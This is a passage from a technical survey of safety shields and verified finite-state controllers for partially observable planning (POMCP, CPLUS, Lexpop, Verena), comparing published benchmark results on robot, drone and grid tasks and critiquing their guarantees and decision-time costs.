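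The tests used three tasks. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid with fixed obstacles. In Refuel, it must also avoid running out of energy, and it has noisy readings of its position and battery. In Rocksample, it must not sample dangerous rocks. POMCP ran 40,000 simulations per step and started with 10,000 particles. The table gives the average return over ten runs, followed by the average seconds per step in brackets. A dash means the program could not compute the whole-model shield within one hour.

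| Model | States | Unsafe occurrences, no shield | No shield | Whole model, every step | By part, root only | By part, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1.0 | 979 (0.09) | 968 (0.20) | 922 (0.12) | 969 (0.16) |
| Obstacle(8) | 65 | 2.0 | 972 (0.14) | 980 (0.19) | 963 (0.16) | 980 (0.21) |
| Obstacle(9) | 82 | 1.9 | 974 (0.13) | 962 (0.32) | 939 (0.18) | 964 (0.28) |
| Refuel(6,8) | 272 | 20.4 | 861 (0.84) | 940 (0.53) | 913 (0.14) | 918 (0.53) |
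| Refuel(9,6) | 470 | 40.0 | 742 (1.19) | 905 (0.81) | −260 (1.41) | 761 (0.81) |
| Refuel(12,8) | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 (1.54) | – | −248 (1.15) | 934 (0.62) |
| Rocksample(6,3) | 4,157 | 0.7 | 1,001 (0.16) | 1,021 (0.36) | 841 (0.32) | 1,062 (0.32) |
| Rocksample(8,4) | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013 (0.54) | – | 407 (0.99) | 1,092 (0.73) |
| Rocksample(9,6) | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 (0.87) | – | −119 (1.33) | 540 (1.40) |

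Every completed shielded run had no unsafe occurrences, while unshielded runs averaged between 0.5 and 192.1. The highest average probably comes from robots stranded with an empty battery, with each idle step counted as unsafe.

However, the unshielded planner faced only small penalties for unsafe actions. It gained 1,000 for reaching the goal, but lost only 5 for hitting an obstacle and 20 for sampling a dangerous rock. Driving through an obstacle was therefore worthwhile if it saved more than five steps. A heavier penalty might have prevented many of these accidents, so the experiment doesn't show how safe POMCP can be without a shield.

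Checking every step reduced reward only a little on Obstacle and increased it a lot on Refuel, where it kept the robot from stranding itself. On the largest Rocksample model, it reduced the return by almost half. Root shields did much worse on several models. An average return of −260 means that the robot rarely, if ever, reached a goal worth 1,000.

This shows a general limit of shields, which keep the goal reachable but don't ensure that the planner reaches it. The theorem in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* guarantees arrival only for a planner that keeps trying every allowed action in situations that recur. POMCP picks the action with the best estimated value and may never try the others.

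Sheng and colleagues call the shield's effect on search time negligible. On Obstacle(9), the time per step more than doubled, though only to 0.32 seconds. On the largest Refuel model, it fell from 1.54 to 0.62 seconds because the planner no longer searched branches the shield had removed.

### Exact supports and sampled ones

Ten runs without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of up to 26 per cent. Pooling all 300 shielded runs, across different tasks and methods, lowers that upper limit only to about 1 per cent. Any stronger safety claim must rely on the proof, which assumes that the planner knows the exact support.

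POMCP represents the belief only with particles, which can omit possible states. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* proves that every non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning, so an omission never makes the check fail when it should pass. It can only cause the more dangerous error, where the check passes when it should fail.

A shielded search can miss rare hazards as easily as an unshielded one. With 10,000 particles and one simulation from each, the root check has about an 82 per cent chance of missing a collision with probability 0.00002. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for root shields and say that a large enough particle set can offer safety guarantees. They describe the other version as safe without this caveat, but it also checks only sampled states. In their grid example, a fifth of moves overshoot, so sampling finds the hazard easily, and tests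 with hazards that common would not reveal the problem.

Tracking the support exactly would fix this problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) does this for agents that learn by trial and error. After each action, the program lists every state that the machine could have reached from any state in the old support, then keeps those that could have produced the new observation. A planner could use this list for safety and keep its particles for estimating reward, but it would then need an explicit list of possible transitions, not just a simulator.

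Carr and colleagues prove that a shield for avoiding bad states remains valid if the list of possible transitions includes some that never happen. The guarantee fails if the list omits one that can happen.

### Building larger shields from parts

*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* also divides a model into parts, but gives each part its own estimate of the support. The machine may take an action only if every part's shield allows it. The table compares synthesis times on four tasks, two of which involve a second moving robot. The time limit was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

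| Model | States | Whole-model shield | Shields by part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(10) | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle(20) | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |
| Refuel(16,18) | 4,609 | Timed out | 860 s |
| Evade(8,2) | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 s |

The listed model sizes support a smaller increase over what other methods can handle than the two orders of magnitude the paper claims. The largest whole-model shield that finished covered 10,368 states, and the largest listed model that needed division is less than five times that size. One further model was too big for the program to count its states in the time allowed.

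These shields protected learning agents instead of online planners. Unshielded agents averaged 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards, while agents with either kind of shield had none. The researchers divided the grids by hand, mostly into quadrants.

The proof shows that no action allowed by all the parts leads to a bad state, but it doesn't show that such an action always exists. If a robot may be on either side of a boundary, one part might allow only west and the other only east. The planner would then have no allowed action and would fail during execution. A winning region for the whole model rules out this failure.

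### When nothing is certain to be safe

The delivery cart that tips over in 2 per cent of its attempts to climb a ramp has no winning policy, so a shield for almost-sure safety would never let it start.

Unreliable sensors can have the same effect. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tested the shield of Carr and colleagues on TaxiNet, which models an aircraft following a runway centreline using a camera and a neural network. The network's mistakes left so many states possible that no support was winning, and the shield blocked almost every run from the first step. On a version of Obstacle with 50 states and only three observations, the shield left the robot without an allowed action in 98 to 99 per cent of runs. On a 344-state version of Refuel, there were too many supports to compute the shield. The shield worked well on CartPole, a balancing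 task in which each observation nearly identifies the state.

A shield for such tasks has to accept some risk, which is difficult even when the machine can see its true state.

### Probability limits with a fully observed state

A simple approach is to block any action whose risk exceeds a limit, but risks accumulate. Three successive actions that each have a 0.1 chance of disaster have a combined chance of 0.271. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which learns its shield from data, acknowledges that a shield with no memory ignores past risk, so its guarantee can fail.

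Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield, even one with memory, can always enforce a probability limit and also allow every policy that meets it. Suppose a coin toss sends a machine into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an action that leads to certain disaster, and the probability of disaster must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, whichever room it is. But a shield that allows both of these policies must also allow a policy that takes the dangerous action in both rooms, which always ends in disaster.

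When the machine is in the left room and about to take the dangerous action, the shield can't determine what the machine would have done in the right room. A shield that allows the action in both rooms breaks the limit, and one that blocks it in either room interferes with a safe policy.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gets a provable limit by pairing each state with the amount of risk still allowed. The machine has to divide this allowance among the possible next states before one occurs at random. In the coin example, it could assign all the risk to the left room or split it equally.

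Heck and colleagues build a shield gradually, first allowing only the safest actions and then considering choices that an agent made in earlier runs. For each choice, the program computes the highest failure probability of any behaviour the enlarged shield would allow, and it adds the choice only if that probability is within the limit. The program can also use new runs to update the shield, but only after a run ends. Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield after every step can allow unsafe policies.

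In a model of drone deliveries, an unshielded agent trained only for reward failed with probability 0.912. When the failure probability was limited to 0.2, a shield that allowed only the safest actions let through 16 per cent of the agent's choices. The new shield let through 74 per cent and kept the failure probability at 0.2. An older kind of shield with no memory allowed a failure probability of 0.479 on a power-management task with a limit of 0.01.

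All these results assume that the machine observes its true state, so they don't apply directly to a POMDP.

### Probability limits with a hidden state

Scarbro and Mangal start with a shield that assumes the state is fully observed, then apply it to beliefs. An action passes if the belief gives a total probability of at least β to the states in which the original shield allows it. They estimate the sensor's error rates from data, so their strictest version requires the action to meet this threshold under every belief consistent with the estimates.

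If an allowed action keeps the machine safe with probability at least γ, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least (βγ)ᴴ, provided the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. In the tests, γ was 1 and the highest β was 0.95. With these values, the guaranteed probability of staying safe over the 20 steps of a TaxiNet run is only 36 per cent.

The table gives results from 200 simulated runs, using the β with the fewest failures for each shield. "Stuck" means that the shield blocked every action.

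| Shield | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck | TaxiNet: safe | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck | Obstacle: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks one estimated belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Checks all consistent beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The stricter shield reduced failures on both tasks, but the TaxiNet difference is only about two standard errors, and choosing the best of nine values of β after the runs makes that difference less convincing. On Obstacle, most of the runs that avoided an accident did so by getting stuck. These shields therefore allow the execution-time failures that winning regions prevent. The stricter shield was also too slow for Refuel. A faster version that samples the beliefs had no failures there when the sensor's error rates were drawn at random, but it got stuck in every run.

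In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the camera network return a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Their shield allows only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set. Their bound for a whole run assumes a fully observed state and a shield that never gets stuck. If each action has a risk of at most λ, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for λ = 0.01 and 100 steps. With imperfect perception, they aim for a guarantee about one action at a time, which requires operating conditions to resemble the calibration data. When Scarbro and Mangal tested this shield on TaxiNet, 12.5 per cent of runs failed and 85.5 per cent got stuck at the setting with the fewest failures.

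Moving obstacles require a shield that changes during the run. The method in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) predicts where pedestrians will go and draws a circle around each prediction, with a size based on recent prediction errors. At every step, it computes a new short-range winning region that avoids all the circles, and POMCP searches within that region. The robot's own position can be uncertain, but the method assumes that the robot observes every pedestrian's current position exactly.

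The guarantee applies to the average over time. With a failure rate of 0.05, the robot must keep its distance in at least 95 per cent of steps on average, so it could come too close to someone five times in a 100-step run and still meet the requirement.

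## Experiments on synthesising verified controllers

A shield still needs a planner to choose among the allowed actions during operation, whereas offline synthesis makes every choice beforehand. Two programs from May 2026 take their candidate controllers from sources without guarantees. CPLUS, by Chakraborty and colleagues, copies the decisions of an online planner. Lexpop, which Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, copies a trained neural network. Both then use a model checker to compute how well the copy performs, and the computed probability is the only guarantee.

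### Learning a controller from a planner's answers

CPLUS (Counterexample-guided Policy Learning Using Sampling) adapts L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for reconstructing an unknown finite-state machine by querying it. CPLUS uses two kinds of query. An action query sends a history to the planner DESPOT, which returns the next action. A model-checking query sends a complete controller to Storm, which returns either a pass or a set of runs that end badly.

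The planner's action choices go into an observation table. Each row represents a sequence of past observations, each column a sequence that might come next, and each entry lists the actions DESPOT chooses as the column's observations arrive. If two rows have identical entries, the table does not yet distinguish their histories, so CPLUS gives them the same memory node. Histories that can't occur in the model are marked "don't care".

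On the coloured grid, with a required safety probability above 0.7, the program runs as follows:

1. The table starts with one row, for no observations yet, and one column per colour. The robot can only see grey at first, and DESPOT answers "right".
2. After one grey observation, DESPOT again answers "right". The new row matches the first one, so CPLUS builds a hypothesis, a controller with a single node that goes right whenever it sees grey.
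3. Storm checks the hypothesis. This is the one-node controller that drives the robot off the grid too often, so Storm returns the run of four successful moves as a counterexample.
4. CPLUS compares the counterexample with DESPOT's answers. At the fourth grey observation the hypothesis goes right, but DESPOT answers "up".
5. CPLUS finds the part of the run that exposes the disagreement, three greys in a row, and adds it as a column. It then adds rows until every one-observation extension of a row matches an existing row.

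| Observations so far | Action if the next is grey | Actions if the next three are grey |
|---|---|---|
| None | right | right, right, right |
| One grey | right | right, right, up |
| Two greys | right | right, up, up |
| Three greys | up | up, up, up |

The third column separates the first three rows, which the second column alone can't do. The four different rows give the four nodes of the counting controller. This controller passes Storm's check, and CPLUS stops.

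In this case, a single run was a sufficient counterexample. In general, Storm collects the most probable failing runs until their total probability exceeds what the requirement allows. Any policy that agreed with the hypothesis on all of those runs would fail at least that often. So if DESPOT's policy meets the requirement, it must disagree with the hypothesis somewhere on those runs, and CPLUS can use the disagreement to refine the table.

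DESPOT samples at random and might answer the same query differently on another occasion. CPLUS therefore stores every answer and reuses it.

### When CPLUS is sure to finish

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that CPLUS is correct, meaning that any controller it returns meets the safety threshold in the given model, however bad the planner's answers were.

The second is relative completeness, which means that CPLUS is sure to finish with a controller if DESPOT's answers form a finite-memory policy that is safe enough. Here, "safe enough" means that one plus the expected discounted reward exceeds the threshold α by some margin ε. The discount factor λ must also be close enough to one for that margin to cover the error from discounting.

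It is hard to know in advance whether a planner meets these conditions. DESPOT chooses its action from a belief, and even a small grid can produce infinitely many beliefs, so its policy may not fit into any finite table. If any policy beats α, some finite-state controller does too, but DESPOT need not follow such a controller. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't calculate the ε that results from λ = 0.95 for each task, and that long-horizon tasks may be more sensitive to the choice of λ.

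If DESPOT's policy isn't safe enough, CPLUS may find no disagreement on the failing runs and report failure, or it may keep refining forever. It can still succeed, because it stops at the first hypothesis that passes, which may be a simpler and safer policy than DESPOT's.

### Grids, hallways and card games

Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with Storm and with PAYNT, the controller search that Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022) extended to POMDPs in *Inductive synthesis of finite-state controllers for POMDPs*. Each program had 600 seconds per task. In a second version of CPLUS, Storm computed a policy beforehand and answered action queries from it, and DESPOT handled histories that Storm had not explored.

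The first tests used random square grids in which a tenth of the cells are holes. The robot starts in a random safe cell, each move fails with probability 0.1, and all safe cells look the same. The table shows how many of five grids each program solved at two safety thresholds.

| Grid | CPLUS, above 0.2 | CPLUS, above 0.5 | PAYNT, above 0.2 | PAYNT, above 0.5 | Storm's best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
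| 5 × 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 × 10 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 × 15 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 × 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

PAYNT needed only one node each time. Because all safe cells give the same observation, a one-node controller can only repeat the same move, so these robots move to an edge and push against it forever. CPLUS missed this simple solution on most of the larger grids because it copies DESPOT instead of searching for controllers. Discounting may have led DESPOT to move back and forth in the middle of the grid, which delays most accidents but doesn't prevent them.

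Storm explored between 3 and 18 million beliefs per grid but still found a value of 0 because it had no safe fallback where exploration stopped. SAYNT could have supplied PAYNT's one-node controllers as fallbacks, but the comparison didn't include SAYNT.

The hallway and card tasks need more memory. In the longest hallway, the robot must go right 50 times and then down, but it can't tell the cells apart. In the card games, the player draws cards at random from a small deck and must work out which card is missing or which appears twice. With three cards and one missing, the player draws until two different cards have appeared. Finding a duplicate is harder because the player has to keep count of every card.

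The next table gives the size of each controller and the time taken to find it or, for Storm, the probability computed and the time taken. "None" means the program found no controller above the threshold within the limit. The player has two draws or guesses per card in the deck, except in the untimed game, where each step has a 0.05 chance of forcing a guess.

| Task | States | Threshold | CPLUS with DESPOT | CPLUS with Storm | PAYNT | Storm alone |
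|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 16 | 0.99 | 25 nodes, 78 s | 24 nodes, 49 s | 5 nodes, 1.4 s | 1.00, under 1 s |
| Hallway, 50 moves | 154 | 0.99 | 53 nodes, 139 s | 53 nodes, 23 s | None | 1.00, 1 s |
| Missing card, 5 cards | 306 | 0.5 | 118 nodes, 45 s | 47 nodes, 16 s | None | 0.85, 8 s |
| Extra card, 3 cards, untimed | 31 | 0.5 | 12 nodes, 9 s | 15 nodes, 12 s | None | 0.64, 183 s |
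| Extra card, 4 cards | 197 | 0.5 | 356 nodes, 225 s | 108 nodes, 184 s | None | 0.56, under 1 s |
| Extra card, 5 cards | 356 | 0.5 | None | None | None | 0.51, 93 s |
| Refuel | 270 | 0.5 | 3 nodes, 5 s | 3 nodes, 1.5 s | 1 node, 0.07 s | 0.72, 289 s |
| Rocks | 332 | 0.5 | 12 nodes, 33 s | 26 nodes, 16 s | 1 node, 0.05 s | 1.00, 7 s |

CPLUS beats PAYNT most clearly on the 50-move hallway. With four actions and four observations, there are about 10⁴⁹³ possible controllers with 53 nodes, and PAYNT can't search them all even by discarding whole families at once, while CPLUS needed two hypotheses. But Storm solved the task in a second, so the result favours CPLUS over exhaustive search, not over every existing method. The untimed three-card game is better evidence for CPLUS, since PAYNT found nothing and Storm took about twenty times as long as CPLUS.

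CPLUS can make Storm's policy smaller even when Storm can solve the task by itself. In the four-card duplicate game, Storm's policy covers 2,526 beliefs, and CPLUS reduces it to a controller with 108 nodes that still beats 0.5.

These thresholds are very low for safety-critical work. A controller that passes at 0.5 may fail almost half the time, and CPLUS need not improve it further. Only the hallway tasks had a threshold of 0.99, and they have a goal to reach but no danger to avoid. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend CPLUS as one method in a portfolio, which fits the results. An engineer could run all three programs for ten minutes each and keep the best controller.

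### The advantages of a stored controller

Chakraborty and colleagues prefer the finished controller to running DESPOT directly, arguing that it has no execution-time failures, takes constant time per step and can be verified. However, they don't measure these advantages, since none of their experiments, including those in the appendices, runs DESPOT online on the same tasks.

A stored controller's constant-time steps and verification follow from how the method works, so they don't need to be shown by experiment. Their value depends on how long DESPOT takes for each decision and how safe it would have been if run directly. The synthesis times combine DESPOT's answers with learning and model checking, so they don't show how long a single decision takes.

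The argument about execution-time failure is weaker for DESPOT than for planners that enforce a safety limit. DESPOT only maximises reward, so it can always return an action, even if that action comes from its default policy. The action may be dangerous, but an action stored in a precomputed controller may be too.

Running DESPOT online might even be safer than using the controller that copies it. CPLUS stops as soon as a controller passes the threshold, and that controller may have learned only part of DESPOT's policy. A fair test would simulate DESPOT several thousand times on each model and compare its accident rate with the controller's computed accident probability.

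### Earlier ways of copying a policy

Researchers were extracting controllers from other policies before CPLUS. In *Supervisor Synthesis of POMDP based on Automata Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Lin (2017) combined automata learning with a modified version of POMCP, for requirements over a limited number of steps. They wanted a supervisor that permits as many acceptable actions as possible, and demonstrated their method on one small example.

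In *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) applied L* to policies that Storm had already computed. More than 80 per cent of the resulting controllers had fewer than ten nodes, and in one case 4,517 states shrank to 12 nodes. CPLUS avoids computing the whole policy first and uses failed model checks to decide what to learn next.

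Storm's policies have gaps where exploration stopped. Bork and colleagues filled them by copying what the controller did elsewhere after the same observation, which sometimes improved the policy. On a large refuelling task, copying raised the probability of success from 0.14 to 0.23. On a small grid, it raised the probability from 0.75 to 0.90, but a different rule, meant to keep the controller small, lowered it to 0.67. PAYNT reached 0.93 on that grid but took 726 seconds, while Bork and colleagues' approach took less than one.

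Extracting controllers from neural networks goes back at least to *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019). That method trains a recurrent network, restricts it to finite memory and checks the resulting finite Markov chain. Chakraborty and colleagues write that such approaches offer no formal guarantees. The network and the extraction step offer none, but model checking the extracted controller gives the same kind of guarantee as CPLUS.

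### Lexpop

Lexpop starts by training a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers from step to step as its memory. The network learns by trial and error in 256 simulations at once, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Because the network learns from simulated runs, training doesn't require enumerating beliefs or controllers.

Discounting also caused problems here. Hudák and colleagues tried discount factors of 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999. They used 0.995 because the best policy changed significantly with 0.99 and training became unstable with 0.999. The final model check uses no discounting.

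A model checker can't evaluate the network exactly, because its memory can take infinitely many values. Lexpop therefore records about a million steps of the trained network's behaviour and builds a finite-state controller that imitates them. It has two ways to do this:

- Alergia, an older automata-learning algorithm, arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches when the actions that follow them are statistically similar.
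- SIG, a new method, trains a second network to imitate the first but allows it only a fixed number of memory nodes. The program then feeds in every combination of node and observation and stores the resulting probabilities for the action and the next node.

Hudák and colleagues tried training the second kind of network directly, but its restricted memory hampered exploration and made learning much slower.

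They compared Lexpop with SAYNT on seven models. Lexpop's training took about 23 minutes and extraction another 2 to 8, while SAYNT had 30 minutes. In the table, higher is better. The first four rows give total rewards (negative when they are costs), and the last three give the probability of reaching a target. Lexpop's figures are averages of the middle half of ten training runs. The network's values come from simulation, and the others from model checking.

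| Model | States | SAYNT | Neural network | Extracted by Alergia | Extracted by SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| Network, smaller | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| Network, larger | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
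| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Lexpop beat SAYNT in all ten runs on each of the five largest models (p = 1/1,024 for each model). On the drone model, the extracted controllers succeeded with probability 0.58, compared with 0.40 for SAYNT's. Hudák and colleagues found that on large models SAYNT relied mainly on its first controller, which had no memory, and could not improve on it in the time allowed.

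SAYNT clearly performed best on the rocks model, where the cost of SIG's controller was about a third higher. The network had done almost as badly before extraction, so extraction doesn't explain the gap. Hudák and colleagues attribute SAYNT's success to its full knowledge of the model, which matters most when the model is small enough to analyse. On the maze, the difference between SAYNT and the extracted controllers wasn't statistically significant.

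Lexpop was tested on far larger models than CPLUS, whose largest test model had about 400 states. CPLUS would be difficult to apply to Lexpop's models because its table needs a row for every combination of node and observation. The evade model has 158,000 observations, so even a three-node controller would need 474,000 rows.

When Lexpop works on a single model, it trains, extracts and checks once, with no equivalent of CPLUS's counterexamples. The drone's verified probability of reaching its target, for example, is 0.58. If such a probability is too low, the engineer learns this before deployment but gets no corrected controller.

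### What extraction costs

Replacing the network with a controller usually reduced performance slightly. On the drone model, the probability of success fell from 0.61 to 0.58. On the maze, the network outperformed SAYNT, but the controller did not.

A small drop in success rate can matter more when failures are rare. The network's success rate on the intercept model rounds to 1.00, so it failed in at most 0.5 per cent of runs. The success probability of Alergia's controllers rounds to 0.98, so they fail at least 1.5 per cent of the time. Extraction therefore lowered the success rate by only about two points but at least tripled the failure rate. In exchange, the controller's failure rate can be computed, whereas the network's is only estimated from roughly two thousand simulated runs.

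SIG's controllers were usually as good as Alergia's or better, and clearly better on the rocks and network models. They were also smaller, with three nodes compared with four to twenty, which made them faster to check. Hudák and colleagues found that checking took up to six times longer with Alergia. But a three-node controller can still be large. On the evade model, the stored table has up to 474,000 entries, each with its own action probabilities, which is too many for an engineer to read through.

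SIG also requires the user to choose the number of nodes in advance. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) points out that performance can depend heavily on this choice and that no algorithm can always determine the smallest sufficient memory. Three nodes worked well on these models, perhaps because their observations already reveal a lot, but would be far too few for the 50-move hallway, where the robot has to count.

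### Memory as a number

A controller for that hallway needs 53 nodes to store a single number, the count of moves so far. In *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a controller store such numbers directly. Their program, Verena, first works out what the controller should remember, then how it should act on that memory.

Their example is a robot that moves towards a wall with two doors, one at heights between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. It gets only one height reading, from a beacon that is always wrong by exactly 1, either too high or too low. The robot stores the reading, updates it with each of its own movements, and steers until the stored number is between 1 and 2. It is then at the lower door if the beacon read too high and at the upper door if it read too low, so it gets through safely without ever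 determining which door it is at.

Verena needs only one variable and a formula relating it to the robot's true height, whereas a finite list of nodes could not store every possible reading. The 30 test tasks had continuous states and actions, and included drone altitude control and descent control for a lander. Verena solved 29 of them, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. A task also counts as solved if Verena proves that no safe strategy exists, which neither CPLUS nor Lexpop can do.

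Verena achieves this by leaving out probabilities and treating every outcome the model allows as one an opponent might choose. It would therefore reject the delivery cart's climb up the ramp, as a shield for almost-sure safety does.

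## Measurements of decision time, memory and policy quality

Speed is the easiest advantage of a stored controller to measure, and researchers have measured it on a phone and a robot arm. Others have compared how well precomputed and online policies perform when each has a fixed amount of computing time.

### One lookup per observation

A finite-state controller makes each decision in constant time, with a single table lookup. The lookup takes as long for a model with ten million states as for one with ten, because the controller does not use the history or the list of states.

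The 53-node controller that CPLUS found for the 50-move hallway uses a table with one entry for each combination of node and observation. There are four possible observations, so the table has 53 × 4 = 212 entries. Each entry needs two bits for one of four actions and six bits for one of 53 nodes, so the controller fits in 212 bytes. Sheng and colleagues ran POMCP with 40,000 simulations per decision. If each simulation went 200 steps deep, POMCP would simulate 8 million steps to choose one action. Many simulations end sooner, but even 1 per cent of that total is 80,000 steps.

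Some precomputed policies are also slow to use. SARSOP stores its policy as a set of α-vectors, so at every step the machine has to update an exact belief and find the best vector for it. According to *Energy Efficient Execution of POMDP Policies* (Grześ, Poupart and colleagues, 2014), the belief update takes up to |S|² operations for |S| states, and choosing among |Γ| vectors takes |S| × |Γ|. With 12,545 states, the update alone could take 157 million multiplications, though the number is usually much lower because most states lead to only a few others.

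A large set of vectors also takes a lot of memory. In *Controller Compilation and Compression for Resource Constrained Applications*, Grześ, Poupart and Hoey converted SARSOP's policies into finite-state controllers. Their program follows the policy for a fixed number of steps, records its choices as a tree, and merges branches with the same choices. The table compares the value SARSOP guarantees for its own policy with the controller's computed value.

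| Task | States | α-vectors | Controller nodes | SARSOP's guaranteed value | Controller's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 7,681 | 1,415 | 10 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Elevators | 8,192 | 78,035 | 20 | −44.32 | −44.41 |
| Tag | 870 | 20,326 | 91 | −6.09 | −6.04 |
| Underwater navigation | 2,653 | 26,331 | 52 | 742.7 | 745.3 |
| RockSample | 12,545 | 12,561 | 204 | 21.50 | 21.58 |

The RockSample vectors contain about 158 million numbers when written out in full. The controller performs just as well and, with two possible observations, has 408 table entries.

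The conversion has only a weak theoretical guarantee. If the tree is D steps deep, the loss is at most λᴰ/(1 − λ) times the range of possible rewards, or 993 times the range for the baseball task, where D = 7 and λ = 0.999. The controller's value is the useful evidence, and the program computes it by solving linear equations, much as a model checker does.

Online planners need memory for their search trees. On Tag, the best planner tested by Ross and colleagues kept about 80,000 beliefs in its tree and had an average return of −6.19, and the 91-node controller's average return is at least as high.

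### Average times and missed deadlines

An engineer can use the average decision time to estimate how much processing power and energy a machine will need. The worst-case time, which is the longest any decision can take, determines whether every action will be ready by its deadline. If the worst case is longer than the deadline, the engineer also needs to know how often decisions are late.

Many papers report the 95th percentile of decision time, the time within which 95 per cent of decisions finish. A machine that makes ten decisions a second exceeds this time about thirty times a minute.

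The 3/n rule used for accidents can also give an upper bound on the rate of late decisions from test results. Three million consecutive on-time decisions support a rate below one in a million. Collecting them takes 50 minutes at a thousand decisions a second, but 35 days at one a second. The rule assumes that delays are independent, but real delays often come in bursts, for instance when another program is using the processor.

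An engineer can work out the worst-case time for a table lookup from the program and the processor, because the number of instructions doesn't depend on the situation. POMCP's belief update is harder to bound, because it needs more simulations when the observation is less likely. Collecting 1,000 particles takes about 10,000 simulations if the observation had probability 0.1, but about a million if it had probability 0.001. The update is therefore slowest after an unlikely observation, when a fast decision may matter most.

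Most online planners are "anytime" planners, which can stop when time runs out and return the best action found so far. If DESPOT has had no time to search, it falls back on its default policy. RTBSS, an older planner in Ross and colleagues' comparison, must finish searching to a fixed depth before it can return an action. An anytime planner can stop only between steps of its search, so the program has to check the clock often enough to meet the time limit. Ye and colleagues changed the published POMCP program to keep strictly to their limit.

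An anytime planner can meet its deadline and still return a poor action. DESPOT's bound on the loss from stopping early applies only to the sampled scenarios, so it doesn't cover hazards absent from them.

Ross and colleagues measured how much a search narrows the initial gap between its upper and lower bounds in one second. The best planner closed 76 per cent of the gap on Tag and between 52 and 58 per cent on RockSample. These are averages over all decisions, so the search may have closed very little of the gap on some. A safety case, the documented argument that a machine is safe enough to use, needs a limit that also holds for the hardest decisions.

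When Ross and colleagues let the planners run for 1,000 seconds on one decision, most of the improvement came in the first few seconds. The lower bound often rose in jumps, so a planner that stops just before a jump may return a much worse action than one that stops just after it.

### The same task with different time budgets

RockSample is a good task for comparing methods because many researchers have used it. A robot crosses a grid of rocks, some valuable and some worthless. It can check rocks remotely with a sensor that becomes less reliable with distance. The robot receives a reward of 10 for sampling a valuable rock, −10 for sampling a worthless one, and a separate reward for leaving on the east side.

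The table gives average discounted returns on a 7 × 7 grid with eight rocks. The first three rows come from Ross and colleagues, the next two from Ye and colleagues, and the last two from Grześ and colleagues. AEMS2 is an online planner that always expands the part of its tree contributing most to the error at the current belief.

| Method | Computing beforehand | Computing per decision | Return |
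|---|---|---|---|
| Always move east | 4 s | None | 7.35 |
| AEMS2, with that policy as its lower bound | 4 s | 0.9 s | 20.75 |
| AEMS2, with a point-based policy as its lower bound | 40 min | 0.8 s | 21.37 |
| POMCP | Not reported | 1 s | 16.80 |
| DESPOT | Not reported | 1 s | 20.93 |
| SARSOP | 177 min | Belief update and vector search | 21.50 |
| Controller compiled from SARSOP's policy | 22 min more | One lookup | 21.58 |

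These results are old, the earliest from 2008 on a 2.4 GHz processor, so the computing times would be shorter today, but the returns are still informative. Every method except POMCP and the robot that always moves east has a return within 4 per cent of the best. POMCP's low return may be due to the set-up, since Silver and Veness had reported 20.71 for it on the same task.

On a task of this size, online and offline planning give about the same quality, and the main difference is when the computing happens. Compiling the controller took about 12,000 seconds, as long as the online planner takes to make 12,000 decisions at one second each. A robot that makes more decisions than that uses less computing in total with the controller, provided the task stays the same.

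Precomputation also helps online planners, though the best ones gain little. Forty minutes of it raised AEMS2's return by only 0.62, but raised a weaker search's return from 7.35 to 19.09. The point-based policy behind this larger gain had a return of only 5.93 when the robot simply followed it, which is worse than always moving east. The policy still gave the search better estimates of the value of different beliefs.

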